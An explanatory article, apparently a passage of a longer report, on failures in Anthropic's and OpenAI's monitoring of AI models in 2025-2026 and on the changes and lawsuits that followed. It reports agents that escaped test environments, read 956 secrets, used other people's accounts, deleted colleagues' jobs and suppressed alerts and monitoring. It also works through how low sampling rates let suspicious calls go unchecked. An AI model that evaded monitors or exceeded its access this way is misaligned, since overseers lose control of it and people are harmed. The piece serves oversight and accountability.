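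Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes an eleven-month period, from May 2025 to April 2026, when its biological classifiers and the logging of their flags were off on its contractors' platforms. Anthropic kept the text from that period, but without the classifiers' warnings.

A log with no flags looks the same whether nobody has asked for anything dangerous or the classifier is off. In this case, though, the absence of flags should have looked odd, because some contractors whose job was to attack the safeguards were deliberately sending requests that a working classifier would flag.

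A developer can guard against this by regularly sending a request that should trigger a flag, and raising an alarm if no flag appears. OpenAI is adding automated probes to its research systems to check that its security controls work.

Of the 1,197 transcripts that Anthropic's later search flagged, 757 came from its own teams and 378 from exercises in attacking the safeguards, according to The Next Web. Staff read the other 62, but only a random sample of 30 of the 378 from the exercises. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

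The exercises deserved closer review, because Anthropic also acknowledged that someone seeking a biological weapon could probably have got a job attacking the safeguards. If five of the 378 transcripts came from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have about a 66% chance of missing all five. Even a reviewer who read one might not recognise it, because a sincere request for forbidden help can use the same words as a test of the safeguards.

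Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But when it published its first Risk Report in February 2026, the classifiers were still off and it had not considered these platforms. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

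### One call in 500

Anthropic also uses Claude to check its own staff's and systems' use of its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists how much of each kind of traffic the monitors check:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Reasoning and answers with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
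| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

After further software has removed false alarms, researchers review about 50 cases a week.

It makes sense to check some traffic more closely than the rest, but Anthropic should have included its security tests in the traffic it checked closely. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. Models with their safeguards removed therefore got much less scrutiny than employees' coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI probably both assumed that a sealed test could do little harm.

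A rate of 0.2% can sound better than it is. Suppose an agent makes 500 calls in one run and the monitor picks each call independently. The chance that it checks at least one is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. But this helps only if the call it checks looks wrong. If just five of the 500 calls look suspicious, the chance of checking at least one of those is about 1%. At the 25% rate, it would be about 76%. The odds improve if each prompt repeats the earlier steps, as agents' prompts often do, because a later call then contains evidence of what the agent did before.

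A developer can also start with the records most likely to contain problems. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI worked this out afterwards, but a reviewer who started with runs of the unsolved tasks would probably have found the message board much sooner than one who picked runs at random.

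Anthropic kept no record of some of its internal traffic, so it could not sample it. In one case from the Risk Report, an agent working for an employee deleted a large number of computing jobs, and colleagues found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't check because it had not logged the employee's use of AI.

### What the companies changed

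OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who must be told of a problem and who can stop or restart a test.

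The pause rule addresses the mistake of June 27 more directly than the extra monitoring does, because staff now need a reason to let the test continue, whereas that day they apparently needed a reason to stop it. The rule might also have helped on July 19, when the first alert came at 12:03 and agents had begun reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store by 14:43. If the rule had applied to that alert, staff should have paused the test by about 13:03.

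Frequent false alarms could weaken the rule, since people under pressure may learn to dismiss alarms quickly. Anthropic's automated monitors, for example, flagged some training tasks as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags, and the tasks stayed in use too long. Anthropic is making flags harder to dismiss.

For its tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that detects when an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor the model's reasoning and network activity as it works. When Anthropic searched its own recent tests again, it found several environments with faulty settings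 that models had used, but no resulting break-ins elsewhere.

Both companies also paused some of their training. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

Monitoring works only while the agents can't interfere with it. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

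### What critics allege

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices, and make it give up any profits from risky practices. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

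*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own timeline partly supports him. The company restarted its security tests two days after finding that something had taken control of an internal server. Its records also show agents using other people's Hugging Face accounts on May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI does not say that anyone noticed this at the time, so the court may have to decide whether a company should foresee an attack from evidence it could have read in its own logs.

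OpenAI replied that the problem is not unique to it, and Anthropic's break-ins support that. But the reply doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on June 27.

Other states have made similar complaints, some of them less accurate. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August over what his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight". OpenAI did have some oversight, since its security tools raised alerts and its staff investigated them. A coalition of 15 states has demanded more transparency. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released", but the research model behind most of the attack was never available to the public.

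Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details so that others could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's technical report largely met the first request.

Critics of Anthropic have focused on its failure to notice the break-ins. In the Risk Report, the company relied partly on its monitoring to argue that it would catch a model behaving very badly. The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had missed three real break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. He overstates Claude's access when he says it had open internet access in all 141,006 runs, since Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained it, but this doesn't undermine his main objection.

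Casar's office also wants to know whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unusual activity before July 23, whether the companies kept network logs from the tests, and who was responsible for reading them. When the office wrote on September 2, Anthropic had not answered. Without answers, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic missed the break-ins because nobody looked or because somebody saw a warning and the tests went on, as happened at OpenAI.
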